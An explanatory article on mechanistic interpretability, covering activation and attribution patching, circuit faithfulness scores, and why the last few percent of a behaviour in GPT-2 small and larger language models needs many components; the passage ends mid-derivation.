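# Long tails of small causal effects in language model circuits

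## Patching, attribution scores and circuit faithfulness

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain these predictions through the network's internal parts. One standard method is to disturb a part and measure how much the model's output changes. When researchers do this for every part of a model on one narrow behaviour, they usually find a long-tailed distribution, with a few large effects and very many small ones. A small set of parts often reproduces most of the behaviour, but reproducing the last few percent can take many times more parts. Researchers disagree about what the small effects are, and the disagreement depends partly on how they measure them.

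### The model as a graph

Much of the work uses a single test task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, sentences that stop just before the last name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model gives every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", measures how strongly the model favours the right name. GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences and favoured the right name in 99.3% of them.

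GPT-2 small is a transformer that turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, which 12 layers update in turn. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the sentence to another, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector being updated at each position the residual stream. Every head and MLP reads from this stream and adds its output to it. In the IOI sentence, heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before and write a signal into the stream. Later heads carry the signal to the final position, where it directs the attention of a last group of heads towards "Mary", which they copy into the prediction.

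Because the outputs add up, the input to any component is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph in which each node is a component and each edge carries one component's output to another's input. With heads and MLP layers as the components, GPT-2 small has 156 nodes, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges. There are so many because every component feeds every later one and each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which determine where it attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. Edges into heads make up 31,320 of the total.

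The graph can also be finer. Individual neurons can serve as nodes, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many studies instead use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, or feature, and its coefficient f is the strength of that feature on the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training favours accurate reconstruction from few active features. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) used autoencoders with 12,288 features for GPT-2 small's 768-number vectors. About 32 of these features are active on an average token. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found that the error term held 1–15% of the variance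 in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and kept it in the graph as a separate node.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its value with the one it would have had on a different input. It uses a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differs in one key detail. For the IOI sentence, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The procedure then runs the model three times.

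1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher records the logit difference.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher stores the activation of every component.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its stored corrupted value. All later components recompute from there, which gives a new logit difference.

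With x for the clean prompt, x′ for the corrupted one and Y for the logit difference, the effect of component n is

effect(n) = Y(x, with n set to n(x′)) − Y(x)

averaged over many prompt pairs. A large negative value means that the model relied on the component. The value can also be positive: Wang and colleagues found heads that push against the correct name, so that the logit difference rises when they are patched out. Patching an edge works in the same way but is more selective, because only the component at the receiving end gets the corrupted value.

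An effect is always relative to the chosen contrast. Both prompts are in English and both call for a name, so a component that handles only those facts has nearly the same activation in both runs and shows almost no effect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If that input replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which differs from IOI.

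The result also depends on the direction of the patch. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda inserts clean activations into the corrupted run, which tests whether one component is enough to restore the right answer. Inserting corrupted activations into the clean run can give a different result when two components do the same job, because corrupting either one alone changes little, even though restoring either one alone may repair the output.

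Patching takes a lot of compute because measuring each effect requires a full run of the model for each prompt. Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes over 32 million runs. Larger models have far more components to patch. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. One way to use less compute is the ACDC algorithm of Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which works backwards from the output and permanently removes each edge whose corruption changes the output by less than a set threshold.

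### Attribution scores

A second response is to estimate the effects instead of measuring them. Write a for a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ for its activation on the corrupted one. Let Y(a) be the logit difference as a function of that activation alone, with the clean prompt fixed and everything downstream recomputed. Activation patching measures Y(a′) − Y(a). A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

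Y(a′) ≈ Y(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇Y(a)

and moving Y(a) to the left-hand side leaves the attribution score:

score = (a′ − a) · ∇Y(a)

The gradient ∇Y(a) is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the activation, and (a′ − a) is the change that the patch would make to the activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so scoring the whole model on a prompt pair takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimated that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 30,000 times as much computation.

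In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges. In their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), an edge's score is the change in the sending component's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiving component's input. They keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores, which retains edges that work against the right answer as well as those that support it. The attribution mass of a set of components is its share of the sum of all components' absolute scores.

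The approximation fails where the gradient at the clean value is a poor guide to what happens further away. Suppose a head already puts nearly all of its attention on one name. A tiny change in its input then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero and so is the score, even though the full corrupted value would redirect the head completely. Hanna and colleagues deal with this by borrowing a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts, made by mixing the token vectors in fixed proportions, and averages the gradients. For an edge from u to v, with z and z′ as the clean and corrupted outputs of u, the score is

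score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥY(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

They found m = 5 sufficient, so their method takes only a few times as much compute as plain EAP. Marks and colleagues blend the component's own activation instead of the prompt. With enough steps, that version converges on the true patching effect, because integrating a function's gradient along a line gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. However, the compute it needs grows with the depth of the network. Accuracy still varies between models and types of component. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) refines the approach further by replacing the gradient with coefficients from another attribution technique.

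### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers use a ranking of components to propose a circuit, a subset of components and edges that is supposed to produce the behaviour. They then test the proposal by ablating everything else. Ablating a component means removing its information, which can be done in several ways.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference sentences contained three unrelated names, so an ablated head still carried the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input, which amounts to activation patching on many components at once. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders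 (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested published circuits under different ablations and found that seemingly minor changes of method often altered the faithfulness scores substantially.

Faithfulness is the score in question. If a circuit keeps the k highest-ranked edges at their clean values and every other edge carries its corrupted value, then

F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupt)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupt))

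Here Y(clean) is the full model's logit difference, and Y(corrupt) is its logit difference with every edge corrupted. F is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the full model.

The meaning of a faithfulness score depends on the baseline. Elimadi's corrupted prompts swap the two names, which roughly reverses the sign of the logit difference. With this swap, a faithfulness of 0.5 corresponds to no preference between the names, and 0.85 corresponds to about 70% of the original logit difference. If the corrupted prompt uses a third name instead, the baseline is near zero and 0.85 corresponds to about 85%. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit of 26 heads achieved 87% of the model's performance, but they divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting a baseline.

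Plotting F against k gives the faithfulness curve. Researchers often reduce it to one number, the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% faithfulness. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of four open models, also selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. This threshold is a convention, and a circuit that meets it may still lack 15% of the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a target by measuring areas. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find helpful components early. The area between the curve and the line F = 1 increases with any departure from the full model, including when F exceeds 1 because the circuit omits components that work against the right answer.

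A circuit can be highly faithful even if the model has a second way of doing the same thing. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits half of the mechanism. Researchers can detect this with a completeness test, in which they ablate the circuit instead of the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Marks and colleagues express the result as the faithfulness of the circuit's complement, which should be near 0. Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard, which also requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same subset of the circuit's components is ablated from both. Their circuit passed with random subsets, but when they searched for subsets that would make it fail, they found some for which the logit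 differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56 before ablation.

### An example with five components

An imaginary model has components A to E that contribute additively to the logit difference. The clean value is 4.5 and the corrupted value is 0.5, which leaves 4.0 to recover. Since the model is linear, the attribution scores equal the patching effects exactly.

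| Component added | Effect when patched alone | Cumulative attribution mass | Faithfulness F(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.4 | 57% | 0.60 |
| B | −1.2 | 86% | 0.90 |
| C | −0.3 | 93% | 0.975 |
| D | −0.2 | 98% | 1.025 |
| E | +0.1 | 100% | 1.00 |

Two components reach 90%, and the remaining three form the tail. The curve rises above 1 at the fourth component because it does not yet include E, which reduces the logit difference. With A and B ablated, the other three produce a logit difference of 0.9, or a faithfulness of 0.10, so the circuit of A and B is close to complete.

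In a variant of this example, whenever B is corrupted, C compensates for most of the loss by adding 1.0 to the logit difference. Patching B alone now lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, so B falls into the tail beside D, although it contributes as much to the clean run as before. The two highest-ranked components are now A and C, and a circuit of those two has a faithfulness of 0.925, slightly higher than that of A and B. But the completeness result changes, because with A and C ablated, the rest of the model still reaches 0.325, mostly through B.

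In the second model, B and D have the same measured effect of −0.2 for different reasons, and in real models a small effect has more possible explanations. It may be a measurement error, caused by a poor gradient estimate or an ablation that disturbs more than it should. It may be measured accurately but be a by-product, such as leakage between computations that share the same limited space in the network. Or it may be a real contribution from a component that does a small part of the work. The size of the effect does not distinguish these cases, so a circuit that stops at 85% or 90% may have left out noise or part of the mechanism.

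## How unevenly causal effects are spread across components

### The original IOI circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 is the usual reference point for how few components a behaviour needs. It uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Mean-ablating all the other pairs lowered the logit difference by 0.46, leaving 87% of it.

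Effects were also uneven within the circuit. To find the heads that directly affect the output, Wang and colleagues patched each head in turn, letting the change reach the logits only along paths that bypass the other heads. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number) strongly supported the right name, heads 10.7 and 11.10 strongly opposed it, and most of the others had little effect. A smaller circuit with half of the 26 heads was about as faithful as the full one. It left out the two opposing heads and eight backup heads, which copy the right name mainly when the usual heads are disabled. When the researchers removed the three supporting heads together, the backups compensated, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

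The 1.1% figure is not comparable with the edge counts in later work. Wang and colleagues ablated only heads and left every MLP layer intact, so their circuit kept all the connections among the 26 heads and between those heads and the MLPs. A method that tests each connection separately starts with many more candidates.

### A faithfulness curve up to the last edge

Elimadi studied GPT-2 small after further training on a billion tokens of web text, the control model in a study of adversarial training. It still ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of IOI prompts. Elimadi scored all 32,491 edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts, split evenly between the two possible orders of the names, and then measured faithfulness at 16 circuit sizes, from a single edge to the complete graph.

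The study repeated the procedure on a second task, Greater-Than. Each sentence gives the year something began and stops after the first two digits of the year it ended, so the model should favour two-digit endings that make the final year later than the starting year. The score is the total probability of these endings minus that of the others.

| Edges kept | Share of all edges | F on IOI | F on Greater-Than |
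|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | −0.97 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.1% | −1.08 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.8% | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 32,491 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On IOI, the first 1,000 edges (3% of the total) recover an F of 0.87, and the next 7,000 add only 0.04. On average, each of the first 1,000 edges contributes about 150 times as much as each of the next 7,000. With Elimadi's name-swapped baseline, an F of 0.91 corresponds to roughly 82% of the original logit difference, so a circuit with a quarter of all the edges still lacks almost a fifth of that difference. The original circuit's 87% would be about 0.93 on this scale, which is higher than the 0.87 here.

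The smallest IOI circuits do worse than no circuit. Restoring only the highest-ranked edge takes F from 0 to −0.97, so the model's output favors the wrong name far more strongly than when everything is corrupted. Elimadi suggests that ranking edges by absolute score includes edges that push the output away from the right answer. One edge can have a very large effect, but here the effect is in the wrong direction and was measured with nearly everything else carrying corrupted values.

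Greater-Than rises much sooner than IOI, reaching a score of 0.88 with 128 edges, where IOI is at 0.13. IOI needs about eight times as many edges as Greater-Than to get close to 0.9, but only about twice as many to first pass 0.95 (16,000 compared with 8,000). Part of the early gap may come from the scoring, because IOI starts from a baseline that favours the wrong name and Greater-Than uses probabilities instead of logits.

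On the Greater-Than curve, F also falls from 0.94 to 0.87 as the circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 edges, although every added edge carries its correct value. Reporting a single "size at 90%" hides this drop, because the 4,000-edge circuit is below 90% even though the 256-edge circuit is above it.

These numbers come from one run on one fixed set of prompts, without resampling. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between neighbouring sizes may be noise. F on IOI stays between 0.87 and 0.91 from 1,000 to 8,000 edges, so the exact size at which it crosses 0.90 means little. The sizes on the grid are also far apart, so "16,000 edges for 95%" means somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000. The general pattern recurred in a second control model, which Elimadi trained on a different collection of web text. That model reached 85% at 1,000 edges, 90% at 4,000 and 95% at 8,000.

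The ranking method matters more than these uncertainties. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ranked GPT-2's edges for IOI with plain EAP instead of EAP-IG. In one set of tests with 5% of the edges, or about 1,600, its circuits scored between −0.85 and 0.40 on the kinds of prompt used to find them. Elimadi's curve reaches 0.87 with fewer edges. The prompts and the exact model differ between the two studies, so the scoring method may not account for the whole gap, but a faithfulness curve always depends on the ranking as well as the model.

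### Attribution mass across features

Elimadi also measured how unevenly the scores themselves are spread, using SAE features instead of edges. The SAE decomposes the residual stream entering block 8 of the same model into 12,288 features. Of these, 1,612 were active at the positions that matter for IOI (the three names and the end of the prompt). The 48 active features with the largest absolute attribution scores account for half of the attribution mass, the top 193 for 80%, and the top 343 for 90%. The average attribution mass per feature therefore falls quickly from one band of the ranking to the next.

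| Features, by rank | Share of attribution mass | Average share per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1–48 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 49–193 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 194–343 | 10% | 0.07% |
| 344–1,612 | 10% | 0.008% |

An average feature in the top band has about 130 times the score of one in the bottom band. But no handful of features dominates, and covering 90% of the mass means inspecting hundreds of them, even though the task is only to choose which of two names to repeat. Greater-Than requires fewer, with 14, 54 and 90 of its 563 active features for the same three levels. The counts are fairly stable, since two more autoencoders, trained from different random starting points, needed 363 and 341 features for 90% of the IOI mass.

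How concentrated the effects look depends on whether inactive features are counted. The 343 features are 21% of the active features but under 3% of the whole dictionary. Studies that report "a small percentage of components" often include in the total thousands of components that could not have mattered on the prompts tested.

### Unequal scores and a slow finish

Unequal scores and a slow final rise in faithfulness are separate findings. They would coincide if effects were additive and all had the same sign. Faithfulness at k components would then equal the attribution mass of the top k, each component would add less than the one before it, and the curve would flatten only because the scores shrink.

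Elimadi's curves do not follow this pattern. On IOI, the edges ranked 1,001 to 8,000 add 0.04 to faithfulness, while the lower-scoring edges ranked 8,001 to 16,000 add 0.07. Some of the higher-ranked edges must cancel each other, depend on edges that the circuit still lacks, or have inaccurate scores.

The two properties can also vary independently. In an adversarially trained version of the same model, 23% of active features account for 90% of the attribution mass, close to the original's 21%, yet it reaches 95% faithfulness on IOI with 2,000 edges instead of 16,000. The comparison is loose, since the features come from one layer and the edges from the whole network. Still, skewed scores are not enough to predict how many components the last few percent of faithfulness will require. Most of the evidence from other tasks and larger models covers only scores.

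### Concentrated and diffuse cases

One of the most concentrated results comes from prompts that contradict what a model has memorised. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" or recall "Apple", and it favoured the repeated word in 96% of cases. The researchers converted each head's output directly into logits and took the difference between the two candidate words. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, two of the model's 144, supplied about 70% of the total effect against the repeated word (33% and 37% respectively). The same two heads oppose the correct name in IOI, and in both tasks they lower the score of a word that appears earlier in the prompt.

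The 70% is a share of the negative contributions only. More heads pushed towards the repeated word, including two in layer 7 and at least two in layer 9. The method also counts only a head's direct effect on the prediction and misses its effects through later heads. But Ortu and colleagues supported the result with an intervention. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the repeated word by five, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the true answer rose from 4% to 50%.

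Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, used the same analysis to reproduce the specialised heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, they found one head that clearly favoured the repeated word, but support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or boosting the two heads that most strongly supported the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether Llama really distributes the work more widely, because converting intermediate outputs straight into logits may be unreliable in larger models. About half of the final logit values also appeared only in Llama's last layer, which they could not explain.

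How concentrated the effects are also depends on the prompts. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Boosting the two heads made the true answer win in those categories and in "Internet and Telecom". In every other category, the repeated word still won most of the time. A pair of heads can therefore dominate the average over a dataset even when their effect is not dominant for some kinds of prompt.

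A third case shows how much the choice of component matters. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that determine whether it chooses a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. They patched all the attention heads in a layer together as one component and the layer's MLP as another. Over 71 prompt pairs, four components had distinctly larger effects than the rest: the attention in layers 24 and 21 and the MLPs in layers 35 and 31. Attribution scores on a separate set of prompts also peaked at layer 24, with a second, lower peak in layers 31 to 35.

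Rios-Sialer and colleagues show that a few layers matter most for this preference, but not how the effect is spread within those layers. A component that contains all the heads of a layer can have a large effect because one head has a large effect or because all of them have small ones. Across their methods, they place the relevant computation in layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network. They list tracing it to smaller components as future work.

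### Attention heads in larger models

Several studies have scored every attention head in models with billions of parameters. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the heads with large effects were mostly in layers 11–14 and at the two ends of the network, and most heads in layers 15–27 had effects near zero. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the most important heads were in layers 0–5, and effects were more even across the other layers. In both models, fewer than 20% of heads had high scores.

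Llama's causal effects appear concentrated in a few components here but spread across many in the fact-conflict study, although the two models are closely related. The studies use different tasks and measurements, and the degree of concentration depends on both, as well as on the model. Zeroing a head removes everything it does, including functions needed for any text, whereas the fact-conflict analysis isolates the choice between two words.

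*Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorts attention heads into those that help with a task, those that hinder it and those that make no difference. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 63.0% of heads were mostly irrelevant to a syntax task and 25.6% mostly helped. For a commonsense reasoning task, the figures were 64.6% and 27.4%. The distributions were very similar in all four models, despite their different sizes and training. In a model with a thousand heads, a quarter would be 250 heads, far more than the handful that usually appears in a circuit diagram.

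The pattern also holds for finding information in a long text. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scored heads in six models by how much they raise the right answer's logit when they read from the relevant passage rather than the rest of the text. In every model, a few heads had large positive scores and the vast majority scored close to zero. Removing the highest-scoring heads quickly damaged retrieval, while removing up to 50 of the heads with the most negative scores left it intact.

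### Edges in larger models

Circuits in larger models are a small share of the graph but contain many edges. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B complete sentences such as "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she". They ranked edges with EAP-IG, added them 10,000 at a time and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 80%. They call these circuits quite small, since 10,000 edges are under 1% of the graph and even 100,000 are under 7%. But 10,000 edges, the smallest size they tested, would be almost a third of the graph of GPT-2 small.

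Broader tasks seem to need more edges. *Query Circuits* (2025) searched for circuits that reproduce Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's responses to individual questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. With 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges (1.3%), the circuits reached a normalised faithfulness score of about 0.6. In Elimadi's curves for GPT-2 small, a similar share of the edges gives 0.73 on IOI and about 0.9 on Greater-Than. The scores and search methods differ, so this is only rough evidence that fewer edges are needed to reproduce a model's behaviour on a narrow template than on an exam question.

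These circuits stop at about 0.6 or at a threshold of 0.8. They support the claim that a small part of a large model recovers much of a behaviour, but they don't show how many components it takes to recover the last few percent. The evidence that it takes many therefore depends heavily on GPT-2 small and on two tasks with fixed templates.

### Which distribution fits

Descriptions of the tail often use terms such as "power law" or "heavy-tailed". In a power law, the effect of the component at rank r is proportional to r^(−s) for some fixed exponent s. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the effects follow a bell curve. The choice of distribution affects the tail's total. If a power law has s of 1 or less, the total grows without limit as components are added, so a more detailed graph would put an ever larger share of the attribution mass in the tail. A lognormal tail eventually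 falls off faster than any power law.

The studies above mostly describe the shape of the distribution without fitting a curve to it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* calls its scores heavily right-skewed, Sheth and colleagues present a heatmap, and *Causal Head Gating* plots the cumulative distribution. Elimadi fits a power law to how much the activations vary along each of their main directions, with an average exponent of 0.92 for the standard model. This exponent does not directly measure causal effects, because activations can vary a great deal across ordinary text along a direction that has no influence on which name the model picks.

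Elimadi's feature counts for IOI can be used to check roughly whether attribution follows a power law. The top 48 of 1,612 features hold half of the attribution mass, which a power law with s = 0.94 reproduces. That power law predicts shares of 69% for the top 193 features and 77% for the top 343, but the measured shares are 80% and 90%. A lognormal distribution matched to the same top-48 share predicts 76% and 86%. The lognormal is closer, but both distributions put too much mass in the tail, which means that the scores of the weakest features fall off faster than either predicts. Three points from one layer of one small model cannot establish the shape of the distribution, but they are evidence against a single power law across the whole range.

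## Why the last few percent of faithfulness needs so many components

Arithmetic explains much of why the last few percent of faithfulness needs so many components, whatever the small effects turn out to be. The simplest model assumes that effects add up and that the ranking orders them correctly. It accounts for the rough size of high-faithfulness circuits, but not for the detailed shape of the measured curves.

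### If effects add up

Suppose that each of GPT-2 small's N = 32,491 edges adds a fixed positive amount to the logit difference, regardless of which other edges the circuit keeps. F(k) is then the sum of the k largest effects divided by the sum of all of them. If the r-th largest effect is proportional to 1/r, the power law with exponent 1, this gives

F(k) = H(k) / H(N), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k ≈ ln k + 0.577

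For the whole graph, H(N) is 10.97. Setting F(k) equal to a target q and solving for k gives

k ≈ N · e^(−(1 − q) · H(N))

Reaching half the total therefore takes 32,491 · e^(−5.48), or about 135 edges. Reaching 90% takes about 10,850 edges, and 95% takes about 18,800, which is 58% of the graph. Under this law, every doubling of the circuit adds the same share of the total, ln 2 / 10.97 or 0.063. Going from 64 edges to 128 adds as much as going from half the graph to all of it, so no circuit with fewer than half the edges can reach 95%.

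For a lognormal distribution, write each effect as e^(σx), where x follows a standard normal distribution and σ sets how unequal the effects are. Let z be the point that x exceeds with probability p, so that the top fraction p of edges are those with x above z. Their share of the total is

share = ∫ e^(σx) φ(x) dx / e^(σ²/2), integrated from z upwards

where φ is the normal density and e^(σ²/2) is the average effect. Because e^(σx) φ(x) equals e^(σ²/2) φ(x − σ), the share is the area to the right of z under a bell curve centred on σ. That area is Φ(σ − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

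With σ = 2, an edge one standard deviation further up has an effect 7.4 times as large. The edges above z = 2 hold half the total effect, and they make up 2.3% of all edges, or about 740. For 90% of the total, σ − z must be 1.28, so z is 0.72 and the circuit needs 23.6% of the edges, or about 7,700. For 95%, z is 0.36 and the circuit needs 36.1%, or about 11,700.

| Distribution of effects | Edges for 50% | Edges for 90% | Edges for 95% |
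|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r² | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 44 | 1,390 | 2,850 |
| Proportional to 1/r | 135 | 10,850 | 18,800 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 740 | 7,700 | 11,700 |
| All equal | 16,246 | 29,242 | 30,867 |
| Measured IOI curve | 257–512 | 2,001–4,000 | 8,001–16,000 |

Under the 1/r² law, the largest edge accounts for 61% of the total, and 12 edges reach 95%. The last few percent require many edges only when the weak effects are numerous enough, and shrink slowly enough, to add up to a meaningful share of the total. Many distributions meet that condition. The 1/r law and the lognormal with σ = 2 both give a 95% circuit in the same broad size range as the measured IOI curve, although neither matches all three crossings.

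In a larger graph, the main circuit looks sparser, but the last 5% of the total effect is still spread over about half of the edges. For the 386,713 edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the 1/r law would put half the total in about 470 edges and 95% in about 197,000. The edges holding the first half would make up 0.1% of the graph, down from 0.4%.

### The gain per added edge

The additive model also requires each edge to add no more to F than the one before it, whatever the distribution. We can test this directly on Elimadi's IOI curve by dividing the rise in F between neighbouring sizes by the number of edges added.

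| Edges added | Change in F | Gain per 1,000 edges | Gain per 1,000 edges under the 1/r law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129–256 | +0.19 | 1.5 | 0.49 |
| 257–512 | +0.41 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 513–1,000 | +0.14 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 1,001–2,000 | +0.02 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| 2,001–4,000 | +0.01 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| 4,001–8,000 | +0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| 8,001–16,000 | +0.07 | 0.0088 | 0.008 |
| 16,001–32,491 | +0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.004 |

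The gain per edge falls by a factor of several hundred between 512 and 8,000 edges, much faster than the 1/r law predicts. From 8,001 to 16,000 edges, the average gain per edge rises to 3.5 times its value in the band just before. Rounding F to two decimals cannot explain the rise, because the true change in F is at most 0.02 in the earlier band and at least 0.06 in the later one.

Sampling noise is harder to rule out. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* repeatedly resampled test sets of 200 prompts, the number Elimadi used, and compared pairs of faithfulness estimates for the same circuit. In the median case, 5% of the pairs differed by more than 0.056. A gain of 0.07 is just above that level, and the steps of 0.01 and 0.02 are well below it. But neighbouring points on Elimadi's curve share the same prompts, so the differences between them should be less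 noisy than differences between separate samples.

Other curves from the same experiments also contradict the additive prediction. If all effects were positive and additive, adding edges could never lower F. But besides the drop on Greater-Than, the adversarially trained model's F on IOI falls from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000, then rises to 0.98 at 8,000.

### What bends the curve

One possible cause is that supporting and opposing edges cancel out. Ranking edges by absolute score mixes the two kinds, so faithfulness can stay flat even as edges with large effects are added to the circuit.

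On the IOI curve, a fairly small amount of cancellation would be enough. Edges ranked 8,001 to 16,000 raise F by an average of 0.0000088 each, so if effects add up and the ranking is right, every edge ranked above them must have an effect of at least that size, positive or negative. The 4,000 edges ranked 4,001 to 8,000 would then have a combined magnitude of at least 0.035. Since they raise F by only 0.01, the supporting edges among them must add at least 0.0225 and the opposing edges must subtract at least 0.0125.

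Ranking by signed score removes this cancellation but introduces a different distortion. The circuit gains all the supporting edges first, from strongest to weakest, so faithfulness can rise well above 1 and return to 1 only as the opposing edges are added. The circuit may pass 95% very early because it lacks the edges that reduce the full model's performance. Hanna and colleagues avoided signed ranking for this reason, although it would have given better-performing circuits.

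Edges that work only together can also delay a gain in F. If three edges form a path, keeping two of them may add nothing, and the whole gain comes when the third is added. If the ranking places them 900th, 5,000th and 12,000th, F rises at the 12,000th edge, although that edge is no more important than the other two. The additive model fails here even with perfect scores, because each edge's contribution depends on which other edges are kept.

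Hanna and colleagues found an extreme example in subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Circuits chosen with plain EAP recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the selected edges came from attention heads that received no input from the rest of the circuit. Such heads have only corrupted inputs, so keeping their outgoing edges has no effect. After the researchers removed these edges, the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits were empty. EAP also scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP too low, although the behaviour depends on that edge.

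A greedy search avoids some of these gaps. It starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that feeds something already in the circuit. When Elimadi used a greedy selector instead of taking the top k edges, the area under the IOI curve rose by 0.81, on a logarithmic axis where a perfect curve would have an area of about 10.4. Some of the poor performance of small circuits therefore comes from how researchers assemble them.

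Finally, the scores may misrank edges, so that useful ones are added late. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments on IOI, circuits built from exact patching effects quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those built from EAP and EAP-IG scores levelled off at about 0.6.

### Values below 0 and above 1

F is a ratio of differences, not a proportion of edges or of total effect, so nothing confines it to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that on clean prompts the supporting edges contribute S to the logit difference and the opposing edges subtract O. The full model scores S − O. Swapping the names reverses every contribution, so the corrupted baseline is −(S − O). If a circuit restores only the opposing edges to their clean values, they push against the right name while all the supporting edges still push towards the wrong one. The logit difference becomes −S − O, and

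F = −O / (S − O)

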